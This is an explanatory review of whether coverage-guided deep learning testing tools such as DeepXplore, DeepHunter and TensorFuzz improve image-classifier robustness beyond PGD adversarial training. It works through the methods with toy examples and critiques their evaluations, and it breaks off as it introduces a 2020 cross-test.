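# Does deep learning testing that generates diverse adversarial examples add robustness beyond adversarial training?

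## Adversarial training, deep learning testing and the claim that they complement each other

Adversarial training and deep learning testing both find and repair mistakes that neural networks make on slightly altered inputs. Adversarial training comes from machine learning research. During training, an attack alters each batch of images to fool the network, and the network learns from the altered images. Deep learning testing comes from software engineering, where testers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many machine-generated inputs to see which ones break it. For neural networks, testers generate inputs that a trained network gets wrong and then usually train it further on them.

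Deep learning (DL) testing and adversarial training look a lot alike, so it is fair to ask what testing adds for someone who already does adversarial training. One answer is more diverse examples. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a testing tool of the same name, says in its related-work section that adversarial training "may overfit to the specific kinds of attacks" that produced its examples, and so cannot guarantee robustness against new ones. It then makes its claim for testing in a single sentence, without a citation: "DL testing complements these works by generating more diverse adversarial examples." *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the claim. The underlying idea is older. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) argued against always training on the closest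 adversarial image, and reported that a more varied set with larger alterations made better training data.

Whether the claim holds depends on how much adversarial training already covers, and on what "diverse" means.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image with a change so small that people hardly notice it, but which a network then misclassifies. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an exact definition. Take a classifier g and an input x that g correctly puts in class c. Another input z is an adversarial example for g at x if

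$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Here d is a distance measure, ε is a limit that the evaluator chooses, and D contains the valid inputs (for images, those with pixel values between 0 and 1). The inputs that meet the last two conditions make up the perturbation set, which contains everything the attacker may turn x into. The most common choice lets the attacker change every pixel by at most ε. A model is therefore robust only with respect to some perturbation set, and in practice only with respect to some attack that searched it.

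Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In this formula, D is the distribution of the data, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and S the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but on the attacked inputs. If the loss were small at the inner maximum, no allowed change could make the network misclassify an input, whatever algorithm produced the change.

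Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by a small amount α in that direction. If the result is outside the perturbation set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point in the set.

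For example, a toy classifier with two inputs might compute the score w·x with w = (1, 1), where a positive score means the correct class. The input x = (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.8, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are (−1, −1). With a step size of α = 0.04, the first PGD step leads to (0.46, 0.26), which scores 0.72, and the second leads to (0.42, 0.22). The third would lead to (0.38, 0.18), but that lies outside the allowed set, so the projection returns it to (0.4, 0.2), which scores 0.6. No allowed change can lower the score further. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that on a linear model the worst allowed change lowers the score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

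So no test inside this perturbation set fails, however sophisticated the generator or varied its tests. Shifting both coordinates by −0.5 gives the input (0, −0.2), which scores −0.2 and does fail, but it lies far outside the set.

Five other attacks turn up again and again in the experiments on testing:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of the full size ε along the sign of the gradient.
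- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats that step at a small size and clips the image back into the set each time. PGD in Mądry and colleagues' version is much the same thing from a random starting point.
- MIM, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), adds an accumulated memory of earlier gradients to BIM, which steadies its direction and helps it out of poor local maxima.
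- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary instead of the worst point within a fixed ε (in the toy case, 0.4 off each coordinate).
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a further gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients at all.

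The overfitting that Wang, Chen and colleagues mention is real, and they cite Mądry and colleagues for it. But what Mądry and colleagues found concerns FGSM. When they trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow range of examples that this one-step attack produces and showed no robustness against PGD. Training on PGD examples went quite differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their larger network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. After training against seven-step PGD it got 50.0% right under the same attack, 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, and 46.8% under an attack that maximises a different loss. An unfamiliar loss function thus did no more damage than a longer run of the familiar attack. (The unfamiliar attack still used PGD to do its climbing, so it was not all that foreign.)

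Wang, Chen and colleagues reserve "adversarial training" for learning from the examples of particular attacks and call the min-max version "robust training". Most later work calls both "adversarial training", and a new method has to improve on the min-max version, which is the stronger of the two. Their worry about overfitting applies mainly to training on particular attacks, but their claim that testing complements "these works" covers both versions.

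### Testing a finished model and retraining it

A tester begins with a trained model and a seed, normally an image from the training or test data. A generator alters the seed, for example by following a gradient, adding noise, rotating the image or changing its brightness. The tester then needs the correct label for the altered image to tell whether the model's answer is a mistake. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) note that testers generally assume the seed's label still applies. Adversarial training relies on the same assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points.

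Next, a guiding measure determines which altered images the generator keeps and alters further. This measure may be the loss, how uncertain the network's classification is, or a coverage criterion, which measures how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. Finally, the tester adds the failing images to the training data, trains the model for a few more epochs (passes over the data), and may repeat the process.

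The analogy with ordinary software fails when it comes to repair. A programmer who patches a bug has normally improved the program, and can confirm this by rerunning the failing test. Retraining a network gives no such assurance. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out that a network can memorise the tests it retrains on, so passing them afterwards is weak evidence of improvement and may well be misleading. The number of failing tests also matters little because, as Ghamizi and colleagues observe, any failing image has a great many near-copies that fail for the same reason, and a generator can produce them in any number.

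The main technical difference between test-and-retrain and adversarial training is when the attack happens. Test-and-retrain produces a batch of failing inputs against one frozen version of the model, while adversarial training attacks the model afresh as its weights change. In the first experiments of this kind, Szegedy and colleagues already kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced part of it with new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they "continually update our supply of adversarial examples" so that these would resist the current model. Mądry and colleagues start the attack from a new random point each time the network is trained on an image.

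The toy classifier shows why this matters. Another seed of the same class, (0.1, 0.05), scores 0.15. The worst allowed change moves it to (0, −0.05), which scores −0.05 and so fails. Suppose that retraining on this failing input changes the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1). The input now scores 0.05, so the model passes the old test. But the worst point in the allowed set has moved to (0, 0.15), where the new model scores −0.15 and the old one scored 0.15. The worst-case score has therefore fallen from −0.05 to −0.15, which a fresh attack on the retrained model would have revealed at once.

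Several rounds of testing and retraining narrow the gap, and RobOT's loop allows for them. If the loop generated new tests for every training batch, it would become adversarial training with the fuzzer as its attack. Testing would then differ from other adversarial training only in the kind of examples the fuzzer finds.

### What "diverse" can mean

Authors in this field use the word in at least four senses, often without saying which.

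Diversity can refer to the seeds, the original inputs from which tests are generated. Ten thousand failing images made from the same ten photographs are less diverse in this sense than ten thousand made from a different photograph each. Diversity can also refer to the kinds of alteration, such as rotations and blurs alongside pixel noise, or to the network behaviour that the tests trigger, which coverage criteria measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the common idea behind those criteria as exploring "as much diversity as possible" in some record of the neurons' activity. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) uses this sense when it attributes a model's general robustness to tests that take "diverse neurons" into account. Lastly, tests can vary in their loss, from inputs that barely fool the model to inputs that fool it badly. Wang, Chen and colleagues say their own selection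 method does better than a rival because it picks tests with "higher and more diverse loss".

Other measures fit more than one of these senses. Wang, Wei and colleagues count, among other things, how many different wrong labels a network gives on a set of tests, which is perhaps best seen as a measure of the network's behaviour at its output.

Adversarial examples can be far apart and still have nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The attack ended at many separate maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions to them from the image were nearly at right angles. Yet the loss at these maxima was almost the same, with no outliers. Measured by distance alone, plain PGD with random starts already produces very diverse adversarial examples. Researchers who propose a fuzzer therefore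 have to show that its examples vary in a way that PGD's do not, and that this variation matters for robustness.

### How diversity could add robustness

Diverse tests may amount to a better search of the same perturbation set. If PGD misses some of the worst points, a network trained on PGD examples stays weak there, and a generator that finds those points would supply training examples that PGD does not. Mądry and colleagues say that training against several attacks can approximate the inner maximum more exhaustively. Their results with restarts suggest that further gradient-based search would find only a little more. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the accuracy of their PGD-trained network fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step run of PGD to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

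Croce and Hein offer better evidence that varying the search helps. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models that had been reported as robust, mostly after tests with PGD or weaker attacks. With the same perturbation sets, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy (the share of attacked inputs that the model still gets right) than reported for all but two models, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Part of the explanation is that when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative loss avoids this. Over 43 of the models, switching to it lowered the average robust accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD from 54.84% to 50.47%. The self-adjusting step size lowered it by only another one or two points.

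Still, this evidence is about measuring robustness and only partly applies to training. Some of the models that collapsed were defences that worked largely by masking their gradients. Croce and Hein single out adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. A network with proper PGD training probably has fewer failures left inside the set for a better search to find, and in the toy example with x = (0.5, 0.3) there are none.

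The min-max objective gives no guarantee for alterations outside the set, and the failure at (0, −0.2) involved such an alteration. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ε = 0.3. It stayed robust for all smaller values of ε, but its robustness dropped sharply soon after 0.3. A generator that rotates, blurs or darkens its seeds could easily expose weaknesses that PGD training did not address. The claim that testing complements adversarial training is most plausible for these alterations.

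It is also where the label assumption is weakest. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can label such pictures correctly, and training on them with their old labels would attach conflicting labels to identical images. A further difficulty is deciding whether testing deserves credit for any added robustness. Adversarial training is not limited to small pixel changes, since S in the objective can be any set for which someone can write an attack. If a fuzzer's rotations help, adversarial training with rotations in S might have helped as much or more. If so, the benefit comes from the wider set, and testing was one way to notice that the old set was too narrow.

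The last way testing could add robustness is by supplying more data. Tests from new seeds expose the model to more of the input space. In the toy case, (0.5, 0.3) was safe while (0.1, 0.05) failed under the same ε, so a tester who altered only the first point would have found nothing to repair. More data helps adversarial training too, and Croce and Hein list it among the things that improve its robustness. But a gain of this sort would not come from the measure that guides the testing. Ghamizi and colleagues warn against crediting a testing method for an improvement that any other source of extra training images would have produced.

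### What a fair test of the claim needs

To show that testing complements adversarial training, an experiment has to start with a model that has already had strong adversarial training, at least the PGD version, and retraining on failing tests has to make it more robust than that training does by itself. Improving an ordinarily trained model is not enough, because nearly any sensible supply of attacked images will produce a large gain. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments, a normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training with FGSM itself, the crudest attack on the list, reduced this to 17.9%. Wang, Wei and colleagues write that they did not compare their retrained models with directly adversarially trained ones. They suggest that a proper comparison would put their fuzzer inside each epoch of adversarial training, and they leave this for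 future work.

The comparison also needs a control that gets the same amount of extra training, because more epochs with a well-chosen learning rate can improve a network even on its old data. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning a copy of the model on the original training set for just as long, and including ordinary data augmentation (such as random crops and rotations) in the comparison. The most informative control for this question is a copy that gets the same number of further epochs of adversarial training, on as many images. The fuzzer's tests add robustness beyond adversarial training only if the copy trained on them does better than this control.

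Evaluators must then generate new attacks against the final model, because examples computed against an earlier model can be much easier to withstand. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network had 86.0% accuracy on seven-step PGD examples computed against a normally trained copy of the network, but 50.0% when the same attack was computed against the adversarially trained network itself. Tests left over from before retraining resemble the first, easier set of examples. *CAGFuzz* (2019) reports an evaluation of this type, in which it retrains a network on part of a set of generated examples and validates it on the remaining 35%, together with the original test images. Success there shows that the network has learned to handle what one generator produced before the retraining. A new run of AutoAttack is a much harder test. When *Robust Active Learning* (2021)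 used it to evaluate test-and-retrain on normally trained models, the improvement over adding no tests was at most 3.23% for its house-number and CIFAR-10 models. Claims about alterations outside the usual set also need to be tested with new attacks that use those alterations, because AutoAttack alone would miss the benefit.

Lastly, the final attack must start from images that were not used to generate the retraining tests. Otherwise, the model may have learned little beyond the neighbourhoods of those particular images, which Ghamizi and colleagues count as data leakage. An evaluation can easily avoid this by generating the retraining tests only from the training set and keeping the test set for the final attack.

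## DeepXplore and later coverage-guided test generators

DeepXplore was the first tool to use a network's internal activity to guide test generation, and most of the generators in later experiments build on it. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) aimed to find varied mistakes in a network without having people label new images. They found that adversarial examples fell short of both goals. An attack has to keep its changes tiny, or someone has to check that the label still holds, and adversarial images exercised only 52.3% of a network's logic by their measure.

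### How DeepXplore searches

DeepXplore uses other networks in place of a human labeller. The tester supplies two or more networks that do the same task, such as three digit classifiers of different designs, and a seed that all of them put in the same class c. If an altered version of the seed makes the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. (The majority can be the wrong side, and a mistake that all the networks share goes unnoticed.)

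To find such an image, the program picks one network at random, F_j, and tries to lower its confidence in c while keeping the others confident. It also picks a neuron n that no test has yet activated and tries to raise that neuron's output f_n. One function combines the two aims:

$$\mathrm{obj}(x) = \sum_{k\neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The weight λ₁ sets how hard the search pushes F_j away from c, and λ₂ sets how much activating a new neuron counts. The program then works through a loop:

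1. It computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
2. It modifies the gradient so that the step will be a permitted kind of alteration.
3. It moves the image one step along the modified gradient.
4. If the networks now disagree, it saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and goes on to the next seed. Otherwise it picks another inactive neuron and returns to step 1.

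DeepXplore's method is much like PGD, but it has a different objective and allows different changes. Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change to images. A lighting change adds the same amount to every pixel, and the average gradient determines whether the image gets brighter or darker. A single rectangle, placed anywhere in the image, simulates something blocking part of the camera. Many tiny dark patches simulate dirt on the lens. These rules restrict the form of a change but set no limit ε on its size, except that pixel values must stay valid. The perturbation set that PGD searches therefore already includes slight brightening, but not strong brightening.

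Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks that classify digits or photographs, predict steering angles, or detect PDF or Android malware. From 2,000 seed inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs for which the networks gave conflicting outputs.

### Neuron coverage on a four-neuron network

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates, where "activates" means pushing the output above a threshold t. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

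$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}.$$

Pei and colleagues' formula has "for all x" where this one has "there is an x", but their prose and algorithm show that a single input is enough.

A toy network with two inputs, a and b, and four neurons shows the difference. Each neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative.

| Neuron | Sum | Output at (0.5, 0.3) | Output at (0.9, 0.3) |
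|---|---|---|---|
| A | a − b | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | b − a | 0 | 0 |
| C | a + b − 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 1 − a − b | 0.2 | 0 |

With t = 0, the input (0.5, 0.3) activates A and D, so coverage is 50%. Adding (0.9, 0.3) also activates C and raises coverage to 75%. (Under the "for all" version, coverage would fall to 25%, because only A is active on both inputs.) With t = 0.5, coverage is 25%, because only A's output of 0.6 is above the threshold.

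DeepXplore would now try to activate B, which requires b to exceed a. The input (0.3, 0.9) activates both B and C, so together with (0.5, 0.3) it brings neuron coverage to 100%. The coverage calculation does not depend on whether the network classified either input correctly.

Real networks can saturate nearly as fast. Odena and Goodfellow (*TensorFuzz*, 2018) cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images gave a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold here too. With t = 0.75, Pei and colleagues got only 26% to 33% from ten random MNIST images.

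Pei and colleagues argue that coverage measures diversity because each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so activating new neurons exercises new rules. As evidence, they compared pairs of digit images in a network of 268 neurons, where an image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, and images of different digits had 45.9. Coverage therefore responds to variety, but the variety in this experiment came from choosing different original images, which a tester can do without any coverage criterion.

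### What DeepXplore's diversity and retraining results measured

Pei and colleagues also checked whether the coverage term made the generated tests more diverse. They ran DeepXplore from 2,000 MNIST seeds with the term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), three times each. They measured diversity as the average L1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel differences) between the generated images and their seeds.

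| Run | Distance, term off | Distance, term on | Coverage, off | Coverage, on | Disagreements, off | Disagreements, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

The distance rose by 7–30%. Pei and colleagues conclude that even a small gain in coverage makes tests much more diverse, and that disagreements dropped because the search targeted different failures instead of repeats of one.

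The measure does not really support this, because it compares each image with its seed and not with the other generated images. This experiment also used only lighting changes, so a larger distance essentially means that the program brightened or darkened the images more. A thousand digits, all darkened by the same large amount, would score as highly diverse. The table does show that the coverage term produced larger alterations and fewer failures.

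Pei and colleagues retrained three small digit classifiers for five more epochs on the 60,000 MNIST training images plus 100 of DeepXplore's failing inputs, labeled by a majority vote among the networks. For comparison, they did the same with 100 adversarial examples and with 100 randomly selected images. The networks retrained with DeepXplore's inputs improved by 1–3% more on average than the others.

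This was an improvement in ordinary accuracy. Pei and colleagues did not attack the retrained networks, so the result does not show whether they became more robust. The adversarial arm also differed greatly from adversarial training, since it used 100 fixed images, about one for every 600 originals, and generated no new attacks as the weights changed. The size of the gain is a little puzzling too, because Pei and colleagues list test accuracies of 98.3% to 99.0% for these three networks, which leaves less than two points to gain. Presumably the retrained copies started lower, or the accuracy was measured on other images.

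### What DeepHunter, TensorFuzz, DLFuzz and ADAPT changed

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) widened the range of alterations, using four that change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four that move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). The fuzzer applies these at random, often several in a row, and needs neither gradients nor a second network.

Several alterations in a row can make an image unrecognisable, so Xie and colleagues set limits. The fuzzer may apply only one change that moves pixels, such as a rotation or shift. It may apply several changes to pixel values, but if these affect more than a small share of the pixels, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the full brightness range. The fuzzer measures these changes against the image just after any rotation or shift, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the unrotated original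 would mean little.

DeepHunter keeps a batch of altered images if the batch raises coverage. It is more likely to select batches it has seldom used for further alteration, but every batch keeps a minimum chance of selection. Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on each of seven networks under each of six coverage criteria. The total number of failing tests ranged from about 19,500 with plain neuron coverage to 54,200 with a criterion based on the least active neurons in each layer.

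On one CIFAR-10 network, fuzzing guided by neuron coverage found no failing tests. After 24 batches the fuzzer could not activate any new neurons, so it stopped keeping altered images. It could then only make single alterations to the batches it already had, and these were too mild to cause a mistake. A criterion that saturates early can therefore stall the search. Xie and colleagues compared the six criteria with one another but not with an unguided run, so their counts do not show that coverage found more failures than unguided fuzzing would have.

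In TensorFuzz, by contrast, Odena and Goodfellow just add random noise to images, with the option of keeping the result within a fixed distance of the original. The fuzzer is more likely to alter its most recent additions, on the theory that these are the most likely to produce new layer outputs. It guides the search by the outputs of a chosen layer rather than a count of neurons. It treats these outputs as a list of numbers and keeps an image if that list is farther than some distance L from every list it has stored.

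In the toy network, the two inputs in the table give the lists (0.2, 0, 0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0), which are 0.49 apart. The fuzzer would keep the later input as new if L = 0.3 and discard it if L = 0.6. A small L makes full coverage much harder to reach than it is with a checklist of neurons.

DLFuzz went back to small image changes. According to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), it was the first differential fuzzing framework for deep learning and makes these changes to activate more neurons. It needs only one network because it compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the seed. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes the same approach, with changes too small to see, a joint search for coverage and wrong outputs, and several strategies for choosing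 which neurons to activate. DLFuzz's changes are therefore closer to PGD's than DeepHunter's are.

ADAPT's contribution was a strategy for selecting neurons that changes during testing, as *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* notes. Wang, Chen and colleagues add that it targets finer coverage criteria than the share of active neurons.

### k-multisection coverage and surprise adequacy

Plain neuron coverage treats an output of 0.01 and an output of 10 alike if both are above the threshold. A framework called DeepGauge introduced several finer criteria in 2018, and Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, restate them in compact form. The best known is k-multisection coverage. For each neuron n, the tester records the lowest and highest output on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections,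 S₁ to S_k. Coverage is the share of all sections, over all neurons, that some test reaches:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{m : \exists x\in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)\in S_m^n\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

Suppose each neuron of the toy network ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k = 4. Neuron A's outputs of 0.2 and 0.6 fall in its first and third sections. The outputs of B, C and D stay below 0.25, so each adds only one section. The two inputs in the table therefore cover 5 of 16 sections, or 31%, although their neuron coverage was 75%. A related criterion, neuron boundary coverage, counts how many neurons the tests push above or below their training range.

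Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that such counts give little information about any individual input. A single input can reach at most one of each neuron's k sections, so it scores 1/k or slightly less, however strange it is. They propose measuring how surprising an input is, meaning how much its activation trace (the full list of neuron outputs) differs from the traces of the training data.

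They give two versions. The likelihood-based one estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new trace and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so that rare traces score high. The distance-based one is a ratio:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}_a}{\mathrm{dist}_b}.$$

Here dist_a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the class that the network predicts, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. Suppose the toy network was trained on (0.5, 0.3) from one class and (0.3, 0.9) from another, and it puts (0.9, 0.3) in the same class as (0.5, 0.3). Then dist_a is 0.49, dist_b is 0.69 and the surprise is 0.71. A surprise well above 1 would mean that the input is farther from its predicted class than that class is from its neighbour.

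Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise scores, from zero to a chosen maximum, into equal buckets and counts how many a test set fills. The maximum is necessary because surprise has no upper limit, and an input can be too unfamiliar to be a useful test, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. Under this criterion, a diverse test set ranges from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

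Kim and colleagues report that retraining on adversarial examples chosen to cover a broad range of surprise improved accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This result bears more directly on robustness than DeepXplore's does, but ordinary attacks produced the examples, and surprise was used only to choose among them.

Researchers are still proposing coverage criteria, and they still disagree about the basic properties of a coverage measure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, examine NLC, a well-performing criterion from 2023. They find that it violates monotonicity, the principle that extra tests never lower coverage, and that its value can depend on the order of the tests. They also question the method used in the original experiments to judge which test sets were better.

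### Building coverage into an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link between coverage and good tests more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner (which looks for a small change that fools the network). The term penalises an image if a few neurons in a layer account for most of the activity, so the attack spreads the activity out and switches on idle neurons. A weight λ, from 0 to 100,000, controls how much the term matters compared with fooling the network.

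They applied the attacks to eight networks for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering. Each test suite started from 100 images spread evenly over the classes, and varying the settings produced 2,095 suites. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties: the share of images that fooled the network, how evenly the network's answers fell across the classes, and how natural the images looked. They calculated the first two correlations for every network, attack and coverage threshold. They measured naturalness with two automatic scores from research on image generation, but only for the four photograph and driving networks, because the idea makes little sense for MNIST's processed digits. Each property gave 64 correlations.

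| Property | Strongly positive (0.7 or more) | Negative for the property |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes tests worse, but their correlations between coverage and defect detection are weaker evidence than this conclusion implies. More than half were weak, whether positive or negative, and for most thresholds the average was close to zero. The attack success rate is clearer evidence. On average, it fell steadily as the weight on coverage (λ) grew, from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at the largest value. Some fall was to be expected, since adding nearly any second goal makes an attack less effective at its first. DeepXplore's table shows the same trade-off between coverage and attack success on a smaller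 scale.

The result for naturalness is firmer. One of the two naturalness scores measures distance from the original images, and no setting supported the idea that coverage helps on that score. Harel-Canada and colleagues also looked at images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving scenes. Many were completely white but still labelled with the original scene's steering angle, so retraining on them would teach the network to output a specific steering angle for a blank image.

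For the spread of predicted classes, the correlations were slightly positive on average, so they do not show much harm. In a separate experiment that gives stronger evidence of harm, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified MNIST images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the mistakes became much less diverse, and 45% of the network's answers were now "8". Images of an 8 activate more neurons than other digits to begin with, so making everything look like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

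Part of the problem is that neuron coverage measures whether each neuron has been activated, regardless of which others were active at the time. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture with both covers the two neurons. A tester who stops there never tests a vehicle without a stop sign. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, but neuron coverage can reach 100% after testing just one of them.

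Harel-Canada and colleagues did not retrain any network on their suites. A suite that causes errors less often could in principle still be better for training, if the network learned more from those errors.

### Coverage and robustness in 100 models

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks of varied designs, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels a lot. They then made three retrained versions of each network, each with the successful examples from one attack added to its training data. With the 25 originals, this gave 100 models.

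They measured robustness in two ways that do not depend on any particular attack. The CLEVER score estimates a lower limit on the smallest change that fools the network, and the Lipschitz constant bounds how much a small input change can alter the output. They compared these with eight coverage criteria using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

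Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one on CIFAR-10, for the criterion that counts neurons whose activation exceeds its range in training. Networks were thus no more robust when the test images activated more of their neurons. But the comparison used the same images for every model, so it cannot show whether tests with higher coverage would have improved robustness.

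For each of the 75 retrained models, Dong and colleagues also calculated how much the added adversarial examples had raised coverage and how much retraining had changed robustness. They found no correlation between the two for any coverage criterion, except on CIFAR-10, where a larger gain in top-k coverage (the share of neurons that are ever among the k most active in their layer) went with a smaller gain in the CLEVER score. If coverage measured the kind of diversity that makes adversarial examples useful for training, the examples that added the most coverage should have improved robustness the most.

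This is evidence against coverage as a predictor of robustness, but it doesn't test coverage-guided generation. All the examples came from three ordinary attacks that were not designed to increase coverage, so the differences in coverage between them were incidental. Dong and colleagues suggest that the coverage criteria may be too easy to satisfy to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones.

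### The case for coverage as a search guide

The best results for coverage come from failures that a gradient cannot find. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation, so that some rare inputs would make it output "not a number". No image in MNIST did so. TensorFuzz found such an input in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient is little help here because you can't tell from an ordinary output how close it is to being "not a number".

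TensorFuzz then compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two gave the same label to each of the 10,000 MNIST test images. For about 70% of the images it tried, TensorFuzz found an altered version that the two labeled differently, with no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Random search with as many alterations found no new disagreements. TensorFuzz also got a small language model to produce six of ten forbidden words in 24 hours, while random search got one.

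These experiments include the unguided control that Xie and colleagues left out, and they are good evidence that coverage can help a blind search find rare behaviour. They use TensorFuzz's distance between activation traces, which neither Harel-Canada and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues examined, so the evidence against counting neurons does not necessarily apply to every form of coverage.

Coverage is less promising for finding adversarial examples, because the loss already indicates which way to change the input. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely come from the part of the search aimed at fooling the network. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since it found more disagreements in every run with the coverage term switched off. Coverage seems to divert effort from finding as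 many failures as possible inside PGD's perturbation set.

Pei and colleagues would reply that a few different failures are worth more than many near-copies, so the number of failures is the wrong measure. That is a fair point, but the only way to test it is to retrain the model and then run a fresh attack on it, and neither their experiment nor Harel-Canada and colleagues' included this step. Yan and colleagues did run such a test, and compared the results with PGD training.

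## The 2020 cross-test of coverage-based retraining and adversarial training

Yan and colleagues retrained one set of networks on coverage-guided tests, trained another set against PGD attacks, and evaluated both sets on both kinds of input. They used eight networks: LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, which are small classifiers for MNIST digits; VGG-16 and ResNet-20, which are larger classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs; and SADL-1, SADL-2 and SADL-3, which classify house numbers from SVHN, a collection of Google Street View images.

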